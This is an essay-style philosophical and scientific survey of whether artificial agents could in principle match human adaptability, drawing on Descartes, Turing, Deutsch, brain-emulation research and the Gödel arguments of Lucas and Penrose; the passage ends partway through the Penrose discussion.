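# Whether artificial agents could in principle match human adaptability

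## What human adaptability is and what "in principle" means

Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century, and computer scientists since the 1940s, about whether a machine could cope with new situations as people do. Today the question concerns artificial agents, which are programs or robots that take in information and act on it to pursue a goal. The question is about what such an agent could learn and do, which is separate from whether it would have experiences.

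Adaptability here means the capacity to become competent in unfamiliar situations through experience, and to keep and reuse that competence. For example, a woman plays a board game she has never seen. She reads the rules, loses the first round badly, notices that the winner bought land early, and is competitive by the third round. When she plays again a month later, she has forgotten a rule or two but starts well above where she began the first time. When someone brings out a different game that also has an auction, she bids sensibly from the first turn. A guest who had already played the first game for years would have shown skill that evening but very little adaptability. If another guest learned it as fast as she did but had to start from nothing a month later, that guest would have shown the ability to gain competence but not to keep it.

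### Responses, skills and the learning of skills

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets cold and off when it gets warm. Its behavior varies with the temperature, but its rule never changes, and it does not improve with experience. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, an early design for a general-purpose learning program, Voss (2002) puts thermostats at the trivial end of a scale of intelligence. He also describes adaptability as a continuum from hard-coded responses with no learning, through the flexibility of an animal such as a dog, to human general learning.

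Skill is harder to tell apart from adaptability, because a skill can be both learned and superb. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, learned by playing millions of games against itself. But as Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of machine intelligence*, it could not apply what it had learned to anything else. When people call a human more intelligent than AlphaGo, they argue, they mean that the human can use the same core set of mental resources for a vastly broader set of tasks. Voss similarly defines general intelligence by the ability to acquire and improve skills, however few the system has at the start. He adds that generality has a drawback. He thinks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would not have become champion, other things being equal, if its engineers had also designed it to learn languages and diagnose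 illness.

### One person or all of humanity

People adapt on very different timescales. The woman at the board game adapts within a single task in a few hours. Over a lifetime she learns to read, drive, cook and do a job, and each skill makes some later ones easier to learn. Over many generations, populations adapt through culture, by passing on techniques that no member invented alone.

Human adaptability depends heavily on culture, as we can see when people lose access to it. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 experienced frontiersmen across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, against the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. They could not catch fish after their fishhook broke, could not make the spears and canoes that the Cuna made routinely, and repeatedly poisoned themselves with the local plants and animals. Six of them died before a British survey party with Cuna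 guides found the rest. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich draws partly on stories of lost explorers in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016). He concludes that humans spread across the globe thanks more to "collective brains", groups that learn from one another over generations, than to innate intelligence. *Book Review* (2019), an essay about Henrich's book on the blog Slate Star Codex, explains the inference behind the stories, which is that if a clever local had simply reasoned out how to live in such a place, clever explorers should have been able to do the same.

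One person's experience is sometimes not enough to show why a cultural practice matters. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide and needs extensive leaching and toasting to be edible. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years, so a cook who trusted only her own experience would see little reason to keep up the full routine. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, which takes this example from Henrich, argues that fairly weak individual intelligence, applied by a population over many generations, can produce adaptations that no single genius could. How this happens is less clear. The blog review criticizes Henrich for leaving "cultural evolution" largely mysterious, and questions whether trial and error plus imitation of the successful is a satisfying explanation. This section relies only on the modest claim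 that a good deal of human competence took many lifetimes to build.

That claim makes "human level" ambiguous, and the choice of meaning changes the question. A person stripped of everything learned from others would set an oddly low standard, and one that hardly describes anybody. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* notes that learning is rarely purely social or purely individual, and that trial and error works best inside arrangements such as apprenticeship. The board-game player herself relied on a printed rulebook and on years of school. So the standard here is one person with ordinary schooling and ordinary tools, and human-level adaptability means learning as wide a range of new tasks as one such person can, from about as much experience. (How to measure range and experience is a dispute of its own.)

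If the standard is humanity as a whole, no individual human meets it. The test would then be whether a population of agents could invent techniques, pass them on and improve them over a long period, and they would have to match the experience of billions of lives. An agent might equal any one person and still fall short of this. For *Will AI ever be as flexible as human intelligence?*, Cashin-Garbutt and Kim (2023) put the title question to 17 visiting speakers at a neuroscience institute in London. One of them, Andrew Alexander of Boston University, made this distinction in passing when he said that computers might become smarter than he is, but that he was not sure about humanity more generally.

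### Descartes's argument

The best-known early case against adaptable machines is in René Descartes's *A Discourse on Method* (1637). Part V imagines machines that look like human bodies and imitate human actions, and offers two tests for telling them from people. First, such a machine might utter words when touched, but it could never arrange words to reply appropriately to whatever people said in its presence. Second, it might do many things as well as people or better, but it would fail at others. Descartes argues that "reason is an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", whereas a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each action. He concludes that no machine could have enough different organs to act in all the circumstances of life. He does not treat excellence at one task as evidence of reason, since even a clock measures time more exactly than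 people can.

Wheeler (2008) shows in *God's Machines* that Descartes accepted that a machine could adapt a little. Descartes regarded the unaided body as a machine, and he thought that the flow of "animal spirits" through the nerves could alter the brain's structure and so change the body's later responses. But he denied that a collection of special-purpose mechanisms, each good within its own domain, could ever match human flexibility. Wheeler treats the language test as one instance of this general point.

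The argument depends on the number of possible situations. Suppose that situations differ in only fifty yes-or-no respects, such as whether it is raining, whether the stranger is angry, and whether the bridge will hold. That already makes 2⁵⁰ situations, about a quadrillion, and a machine with one organ per situation would need as many organs. Cottingham, in *The Immaterial Soul and the Embodied Human Being* (2023), wonders whether Descartes might have hesitated had he known that the brain has many billions of neural connections. Perhaps, but having more parts does not help much by itself. Thirty-four such respects are enough to require about 17 billion organs, and each further one doubles the number.

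The weak point is the premise that every action needs its own arrangement, because one short procedure can replace a vast number of separate arrangements. A table listing the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, for example, would have 10²⁰ entries. The method children learn at school needs only the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. Descartes had no example of a machine that worked this way with any generality. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing's 1948 remark that the very limited machinery in use until about 1940 had encouraged the belief that machines could do only straightforward, even repetitive, jobs.

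In the French text, Descartes calls the machine "morally impossible", which Wheeler, following Cottingham, reads as impossible for all practical purposes. On that reading, Descartes's claim is empirical, and later science could prove it wrong. Cottingham's essay *Cartesian dualism* (2006) likewise finds Descartes's scientific discussions of the mind far less dogmatic than his metaphysical ones. Descartes did go on to conclude that the rational soul could not arise from matter and that God must have created it specially, but his argument about the number of organs a machine would need does not establish this.

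### Machines that compute and machines that learn

Turing supplied the general-purpose machine that Descartes lacked. A Turing machine, which he described in 1936, is an idealized device with an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of symbol and internal state, the table fixes what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Turing proved that a single machine, the universal machine, can simulate any other if its tape carries a description of that machine. Ordinary computers are fast, finite approximations of the universal machine, so the same hardware can run both a chess program and a payroll program.

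Wheeler doubts that this answers Descartes. A general-purpose reasoner must search a huge store of facts and rules for the few that matter now, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem. Wheeler borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot drags a wagon out of a room to rescue its power source, but brings along the bomb that is also on the wagon. An improved robot checks every side effect of every plan and so never moves. Special-purpose mechanisms avoid the frame problem because each responds only to its own narrow set of cues, but then Descartes's objection about the number of mechanisms needed applies again. Wheeler suggests that the way out may be to drop the claim that human reason is universal. If it works in a wide range of situations but not in every one, a collection of special-purpose mechanisms has a better chance of matching it. Using one ordinary person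 as the standard already accepts that limit.

A universal machine also needs a source of programs. If an engineer has to write a new one for every task, Descartes's difficulty remains, because there are too few programmers to write them all. Machine learning is the attempt to have the machine acquire its own procedures. A trained model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The resulting skill is stored in the weights rather than in rules someone wrote, and developers usually fix the weights before they release the model.

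In-context learning happens after that point. A user can describe an invented game to a language model (a model that developers train on large amounts of text), and the model may then play it passably in the same session, using the description and the moves so far, without any change to its weights. The model loses this ability when the session ends, unless the harness, the software around the model, saves notes and supplies them again. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make actions that led to higher reward more likely. Shevlin and colleagues call this AI's version of associative learning, through which an animal learns to link an action with food. AlphaGo's self-play used reinforcement learning. The board-game player needed something like in-context learning for the first evening and something like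 a lasting change of weights for the month after, and she managed both without anyone retraining her.

### Grades of possibility

"Could a machine do this?" has several meanings, and people who disagree about the answer often have different ones in mind.

| Grade | What it requires | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | No contradiction | A signal faster than light | A married bachelor |
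| Physically possible | Consistency with the laws of nature | A voyage of many centuries to another star | A signal faster than light |
| Computable | A step-by-step procedure that works it out, given unlimited time and memory | Perfect play at chess | A procedure that tells, for every program, whether it will ever stop |
| Tractable | Time and memory that do not explode as the problem grows | Sorting a list of names | Perfect play at chess on larger and larger boards |
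| Buildable now | Present tools, knowledge and money | A passenger jet | A city on Mars |

These senses of "in principle" can't be ranked in a single order from weakest to strictest, because logical and physical possibility apply to things and events, while computability and tractability apply to problems. Computability is also defined using a Turing machine, which has an endless tape that no one could build.

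Here, "in principle" means not ruled out by logic, physics or the limits of computation, whatever engineers can build today. Those limits include tractability, because better hardware does not make a method practical if its work doubles with each added item. With a hundred items, such a method takes about 10³⁰ steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about forty thousand years, and ten more items would multiply that time by about a thousand. Descartes's argument fits best as one about tractability. He could conceive of the adaptable machine without contradiction, but he thought the number of parts it needed would grow too large.

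Some of the neuroscientists who spoke to Cashin-Garbutt and Kim did not separate what is possible in practice from what is possible in principle. Teresa Guillamón Vivancos answered no, arguing that people cannot reproduce outside themselves what they do not yet understand. Alison Barth thought that it would happen but worried about how much energy it would take. Both remarks are mainly about engineering, and both could be right even if there is no barrier in principle. André Fenton of New York University separated the two questions. His intuition was that it would not happen for a very long time, "but in principle why not!"

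## The argument that nothing in principle stands in the way

When Fenton said "in principle why not!", he left it to others to name an obstacle. The argument that there is none starts from the fact that adaptable things already exist, namely people. If people learn as they do because of how their brains and bodies work, then a machine that worked the same way in the relevant respects should learn as they do. As numbered premises, the argument runs:

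1. Human adaptability is a capacity of a physical system, namely a brain in a body.
2. A computer can work out what that system does, closely enough to preserve the capacity.
3. A computer that works this out, joined to sensors and limbs, has the capacity too.
4. So an artificial agent could have human-level adaptability.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The copied brain is only one example of a program that would match human adaptability. The conclusion does not imply that copying a brain would be a sensible way to build such an agent, or that today's methods will lead to one.

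*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), an essay on whether machines will overtake human intelligence, gives a well-known version of the argument. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, and that people will be able to emulate it before long, by which he means within centuries. If they do, there will be artificial intelligence at least equal to the average person's. He concludes that it will exist before long unless something like a nuclear war, or a decision not to go ahead, prevents people from using their abilities. This prediction is harder to defend than a claim about possibility. If people kept trying for several thousand years, with no disaster to stop them, and never succeeded, the prediction would have failed, but the conclusion of the numbered argument could still be true.

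### The brain as a physical system

Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine on the grounds that every other organ appears to be one. For human adaptability there is more direct evidence, because a physical injury can take away part of it and leave much of the rest. People who lose the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides can still talk and reason, but they form almost no lasting memories of new events. They are somewhat like the guest who learned the board game quickly and had to start from nothing a month later.

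Someone could still hold, with Descartes, that a nonphysical mind does some of the thinking and that the injury only cuts its connection to the body. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this strong form, in which nonphysical processes change what the brain does. He adds that it might be possible to emulate even these processes, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled. His position seems fair, because no experiment has found a place in the brain where ordinary physical causes fail to operate, and nobody has yet traced all of those causes.

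The physical system behind human adaptability may extend beyond the brain to include hormones, muscles or the feel of a tool in the hand. A computer would then have more to compute, but the extra parts are physical too.

### The Church-Turing thesis and Deutsch's principle

The Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward separately in 1936, says that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following a step-by-step procedure with pencil and paper. A falling stone or a firing neuron is not following a procedure in that sense, so the thesis leaves open whether a Turing machine can calculate what either will do. People still often cite it to defend the claim that a computer can work out what a brain does, an inference the philosopher Jack Copeland calls the Church-Turing fallacy.

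The argument therefore needs a claim about physics. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist in finite form. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on the outputs could distinguish the computer from the system, even statistically. He insists that this is an empirical principle, like the conservation of energy. Even pocket calculators work only because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that add. Logic does not forbid a device that correctly reports, for every program, whether it will ever stop, which no Turing machine can do. An ordinary computer could refute a claim to have such a device by finishing a program that the device had said would run forever.

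An ordinary Turing machine does not satisfy the principle if the world is as classical physics describes it. Because classical quantities vary continuously, a classical system has more possible states than there are finite descriptions to give the machine, so the machine can only approximate it. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, a quantum version of Turing's machine. He showed that it could perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, roughly one with a limited number of distinguishable states. It can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can, but it does some tasks faster.

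Physicists knew little about whether real systems have a finite number of distinguishable states, but Deutsch thought that what they did know suggested that they do. If the theory of black-hole thermodynamics is right, a region enclosed by a surface of area *A* can have at most exp(*Ac*³/4ℏ*G*) such states, where *c* is the speed of light, *G* the gravitational constant and ℏ the reduced Planck constant. For a tenth of a square metre, about enough to enclose a brain, the exponent is roughly 10⁶⁸, so the maximum number of states is enormous but finite. Deutsch wrote that the question would have to stay open until physicists understood the universe better.

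Deutsch was later less cautious. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, he wrote that artificial general intelligence "must be possible" because computation is universal, and that he had proved this universality in the 1980s. This overstates his 1985 result, which was that quantum theory is compatible with the principle of universality. Whether nature obeys the principle depends on whether quantum theory and some assumptions about finite states hold for everything. They have a very good record, so the premise that a computer can work out what a brain does is well supported, but mathematics alone does not guarantee it.

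A system with a finite number of states is also computable in a trivial sense, because a table could list what each state leads to. With exp(10⁶⁸) rows, that table would be a far worse case of Descartes's explosion. The premise is more than trivial because the brain does its work with about 1.4 kilograms of tissue. A compact mechanism therefore exists, and a program can follow it instead of listing its results.

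### Noise and limited precision

One objection to the idea that a digital machine could match a brain is that the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies smoothly, while a computer stores it to a limited number of digits. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) granted that a small error in the size of a nerve impulse could make a large difference to what follows. He replied with the example of a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine of the period. A digital computer could not predict exactly what answer the analyser would give when asked for the value of π. But it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

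Noise in the brain strengthens the reply. Molecules jostle, and the channels that let charge through a neuron's membrane open and close partly at random. This noise scrambles the twentieth decimal place of the voltage almost at once, so nothing a person reliably does can depend on it. Noise also helps in Deutsch's proof, because his quantum computer can match noisy systems exactly. It can only approximate a system perfectly sealed off from its surroundings, but the laws of thermodynamics rule out such systems.

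An emulation would still drift away from the person it copied as small differences grew. Similarly, a weather model run for a simulated year gets next June's storms wrong but still produces believable storms. That kind of accuracy is enough to reproduce a capacity such as adaptability. If a few neurons had fired differently, the woman at the board game might have bought a different piece of land in the second round, but she would presumably still have been competitive by the third. There is some evidence that memory tolerates much cruder disturbance. In a 2026 *Science* paper listed in the Carboncopies Foundation's *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation*, Lin and colleagues found that a hibernation-like state removed about half the synapses (the connections between neurons) in the mouse hippocampus, yet the memories survived.

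Noise rules out only processes that depend on unlimited precision. Whether a program will ever stop is a yes-or-no question, and a yes-or-no answer can survive a good deal of noise. Someone can therefore accept everything above about decimal places and still think, as the physicist Roger Penrose does on the basis of Gödel's theorem, that the brain does something no Turing machine can do. Chalmers replies to Penrose that if the brain exploits some nonalgorithmic quantum process, engineers might build a device that exploits it too. Such a device would not be an ordinary computer, but the conclusion requires only that it be artificial.

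### Multiple realizability

A capacity is multiply realizable if things made of different materials, or built on different plans, can all have it. For example, people can add with pencils, beads on wires, brass wheels or transistors, and each process counts as adding because of how the number that comes out relates to the numbers that go in. Turing pointed out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer designed in the nineteenth century, was to be entirely mechanical. He concluded that the use of electricity in both modern computers and nervous systems is not an important similarity between them. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam and other philosophers extended the idea to minds, arguing for instance that an octopus could be in pain even though its nervous system is very unlike a human's.

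Human adaptability, as defined, is a matter of which tasks an agent can learn and how much experience it needs to learn them. The definition doesn't require the agent to be made of cells. Researchers might discover that only living tissue can support such learning, but the definition alone doesn't imply it.

Not every material can do every job. A working knife can't be made of water vapour, and an adding machine that took a century per sum would be useless. Multiple realizability also leaves open how much of the original an engineer has to copy. The organization that matters might be the connections between neurons, the chemistry inside each cell, or something much coarser. An engineer who copied too little would build something that resembled the original but did not learn.

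### Simulating and duplicating

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle objected that simulating something is different from producing it, just as a computer model of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. His best-known example is a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with an English rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes back answers that a native speaker could have written. Searle argued that the man understands none of it, and that a computer running a program is in the same position.

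Whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what is being simulated. Simulated rain is not rain, because rain has to be water. But a computer that simulates someone doing long division gets the right quotient, and a simulated chess player that controls a robot arm wins real games. Adaptability is like division and chess in this respect, because it consists in what an agent becomes able to do. Searle's Chinese room already answers questions correctly, and he objects that it lacks understanding. Chalmers sets such objections aside by stipulating that intelligence is measured purely by behavior. He remarks that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

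This reply covers only behavior. Even if Searle is right about understanding, an emulation could still learn to drive, provided it ran fast enough. An emulation that took an hour to compute one second of brain activity might learn algebra, but it could not learn to catch a ball.

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 objection is harder to dismiss, because he attacked the behavioral measure itself. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. It would talk like a person but would obviously be stupid, since it only looks things up. But if there are just a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, there are 10⁶⁰ possible conversations after twenty turns, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Nobody could build Block's machine, for the reason Descartes gave about organs. A machine of ordinary size that keeps replying well to whatever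 people say must produce its replies in some other way.

### Turing's child machine

If the capacity to adapt is what counts, an artificial agent does not have to copy an adult's brain. Turing traced the adult mind to three sources: its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, which would make the starting program fairly easy to write.

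Turing expected that finding a good child machine would take more than one attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and keep the better one. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. The experimenter could teach with rewards and punishments, so that the machine would repeat actions that led to a reward. Turing had taught one machine a few things this way, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

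The proposal is also part of Turing's answer to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Babbage's engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines surprised him all the time. He thought people imagine otherwise because they assume that once they know some facts, they see all the consequences at once. This reply is not quite enough, since a calculator can surprise someone who has made a mistake in a sum. Learning is a better answer, because the person who writes a learning program knows the rule by which it changes, but what it ends up able to do depends on the experience it gets afterwards. Lovelace's remark is true of such a machine only in the sense that someone ordered it to learn. Turing expected that a machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

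Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. He offered a research proposal and replies to objections instead. His comparison of a child's brain to a new notebook is doubtful, because an infant may start with a great deal of mechanism, which would make the first program much harder to write. Deutsch has a similar worry. Though he is one of the most confident believers in the argument from physics, he thinks it gives engineers almost no help. He holds that programmers cannot specify the ability that distinguishes human brains in the way they specify a program's other functions, and in 2012 he thought the field had made no progress toward it in sixty years. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of his later Cambridge talk, *Knowledge creation and its risks*, lists his view that such intelligence is inevitable but very hard to create,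 with no sign that it is imminent.

### What an emulation would need

Brain emulation is the route for which people have tried to estimate the resources needed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. This difference matters for adaptability because a new task is by definition missing from the record of what someone has already done.

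To emulate a brain, researchers have to map its wiring, record its neurons in action to learn how each one responds, and run the resulting model on a computer connected to a real or simulated body. The wiring map comes from dead tissue. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Recording is much harder because the animal has to be alive.

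The computing load of simulating a brain depends on how much detail the model includes. For the mouse, Zanichelli and colleagues put the load at 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each neuron. The low figures are for models that treat a neuron as a single point, and the high ones are for models that divide it into five compartments. The whole mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, would need around 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and on the order of a hundred trillion synapses. At the same load per neuron, it would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and one to three petabytes. The fastest supercomputers already exceed 10¹⁸ operations a second, although moving data between their processors would be a serious bottleneck.

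Those human figures are probably too low, though no one knows by how much. If learning depends on the chemistry inside each cell, a model might need thousands or millions of times more computation. Even a millionfold increase would be a severe engineering problem but not an obstacle in principle, because the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons and synapses. A brain twice the size takes about twice as much, so emulation at any of these levels of detail is tractable in the sense used in the first section.

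### From worm to mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed progress in emulating the brains of five species, and the project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), gives the approximate sizes of those brains.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans* | about 300 | about ten complete maps | basic behaviors in a simulated body |
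| Larval zebrafish | under a million | whole brain imaged, checking under way | some eye movements and responses to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | under 200,000 | complete | circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | a cubic millimetre of cortex | small pieces of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | a cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | tests of scale with simplified neurons |

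The fruit fly currently offers the best test, because its wiring map, or connectome, is complete and biologists already know what many of its neurons do. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) asked how much a fly's wiring can do on its own. They turned the connectome of one female fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They took the neuron settings from an earlier model without adjusting them.

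Each model neuron is a single voltage *v* that obeys the equation 20 d*v*/d*t* = −52 − *v* + *g*, with time in milliseconds and voltage in millivolts. Without input, the voltage returns to −52. A spike from another neuron raises or lowers *g* by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, and this change fades within a few milliseconds. When *v* passes −45, the neuron fires, resets, and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. So about 160 excitatory synapses have to deliver a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

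Minnick and colleagues first stimulated 15 pathways in the model whose roles biologists know from living flies, using criteria for success they had written down in advance. Seven passed outright. One of the failures involved the giant fiber, a neuron that triggers the escape jump in living flies. In the model, its signal did not reach the motor neuron for the jump. The living connection is partly electrical, but the map records only chemical synapses. When the researchers added a stand-in for the electrical part by hand, the pathway worked.

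The researchers then put the network in a simulated body and let 20 simulated flies search nine arenas for 32 sources of odor. The flies reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, the figure fell to 18%. They also replayed the network's recorded leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, without sensory correction. Flies driven by these commands reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% for flies that started in the same position with working senses. This difference is a good reason to include the phrase "joined to sensors and limbs" in the argument.

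The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because a rule the researchers wrote by hand turned the fly toward or away from the stronger side of the odor. The network mainly supplied a measure of how attractive the odor was, which was produced by a brain region called the mushroom body. In a separate arena with three sources, flies without the mushroom body reached none, but the same flies reached all three when the researchers fixed the measure at a constant value. A constant could therefore replace the network's contribution to steering in that test.

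The simulated flies could also be trained to avoid an odor. When the researchers paired the odor with a punishment signal that weakened certain synapses, flies that had approached it turned away after one training episode. But in the network as mapped, the punishment had almost the same effect without the odor, so the flies had not learned to connect the two. They did so only after the researchers cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its mapped value. This is real learning from experience, but the researchers supplied the punishment signal from outside and chose both the lesson and the synapses that would change. Living flies can do much more than this, and people vastly more.

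Other groups train the model instead. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into the structure of a whole-body controller. Training usually makes movement more accurate, but it also makes it harder to judge how much the wiring contributes. Minnick and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trained decoder connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body, and the body walked like a fly.

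Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* quotes a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping the wiring of one mouse brain. The imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and checking the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Better software has since made the checking much cheaper. Recording neural activity is the harder problem. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm, and physical limits may prevent anyone from doing it in a mammal. Researchers would then have to infer how neurons behave from their structure, which they cannot yet do reliably. The project's summary suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, but the field's earlier forecasts are a reason for some caution. According to an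 article on the State of Brain Emulation Report site, the Blue Brain project began in 2005, its goals later became part of a European project costing about €1 billion, and several of those goals proved harder than expected.

The fly results mildly support the premise that a computer can work out what a brain does. The simulated jump pathway failed because the map leaves out a known physical part, and it worked once someone added a substitute. If brains did something that no computer could reproduce, one would eventually expect failures that no added part could fix. Nobody has reported such a failure, but the models are still so incomplete that it would be hard to recognize. Most of the support for the premise comes from physics, and emulation has so far added only a little.

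### What evolution's success shows

Chalmers has another argument, which does not require copying a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. He suggests adding the premise that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so that anyone who disagrees has to point to outside intervention, a nonmechanical process, or extraordinary luck.

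The appeal to luck is stronger than it looks, because of a selection effect. Intelligence might evolve on half of all suitable planets, or on only one in 10²⁰ in a universe with enough planets for it to happen somewhere. In both cases, everyone who examines their own planet's history will find that intelligence evolved there, because the other planets have nobody to look. Since this observation has a probability of 1 in both cases, human existence alone cannot show that evolution finds intelligence easily, or that a similar search by engineers would succeed in a reasonable time.

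Part of the reply is that the selection effect does not guarantee intelligence in other animals, so their intelligence still counts as evidence. People had to find themselves on a planet where their own ancestors became intelligent, but that planet did not also have to contain clever octopuses and crows. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple nervous system, so flexible problem-solving has evolved more than once from simple beginnings. This evidence does not cover the steps that happened only once, such as the step from an ape's abilities to a person's, or the much earlier steps that all these animals share. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence, which philosophers dispute, hold that existing at all favors the hypothesis on which more observers exist, and so the hypothesis that intelligence evolves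 easily.

The question of possibility doesn't depend on settling any of this. The selection effect bears on how hard intelligence is to find. Even if evolution succeeded on only one planet in 10²⁰, it produced a physical system that adapts as people do. Engineers also would not have to repeat evolution's blind search, since they have billions of working examples to study.

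## The objection that human thought is not computable

The premise that a computer can calculate what a brain does rests mostly on the past success of physics. Some critics think they can show the premise is false without waiting for experiments. J.R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue from a theorem of logic that human understanding is not a computation. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that the brain is too complex for any mathematics to describe well enough.

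### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of starting statements, or axioms, with exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic cannot prove some true statements.

A toy machine, adapted from one by the logician Raymond Smullyan, shows how a system that prints only truths can leave a truth unprinted. The machine prints strings of the letters N and R. "NR" followed by any string means that the machine never prints that string written twice in a row, so NRR means that it never prints RR. NRNR means that the machine never prints NR written twice, which is NRNR itself. If the machine prints NRNR, it has printed a falsehood. So if it prints only truths, it never prints NRNR, and NRNR is therefore true.

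Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, he could then construct a sentence G(F) that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G(F), it would also prove that a proof of G(F) exists, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. That would contradict G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is true.

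F can also prove that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. A consistent F therefore can't prove its own consistency, because it could then prove G(F). For example, someone could write a program that lists everything F proves and stops if it reaches 0 = 1. If F is consistent, the program runs forever, but F can't prove that it will.

### From the theorem to the mind

The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

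1. A machine has finitely many parts and follows definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce its Gödel sentence.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the machine is not a complete model of that person's mind, and the same goes for any other machine.

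An engineer could add the missing sentence as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine would have a new Gödel sentence. Lucas also considers a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically. The rule for adding them is part of the machine, so the machine still corresponds to a formal system with its own Gödel sentence. Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who wins in this way beats only one machine at a time, and that another machine might answer correctly. Lucas replies that he is asking whether any single machine could do everything a mind can do, not whether minds are superior, and that one failure per machine is enough to show that none could.

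Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He applies it to the methods that mathematicians share rather than to any one person. He concludes that mathematicians do not find truths with an algorithm they can know to be sound. An algorithm is sound if everything it proves is true. If mathematicians knew their algorithm was sound, they would also know that its Gödel sentence is true, but the algorithm cannot prove that sentence.

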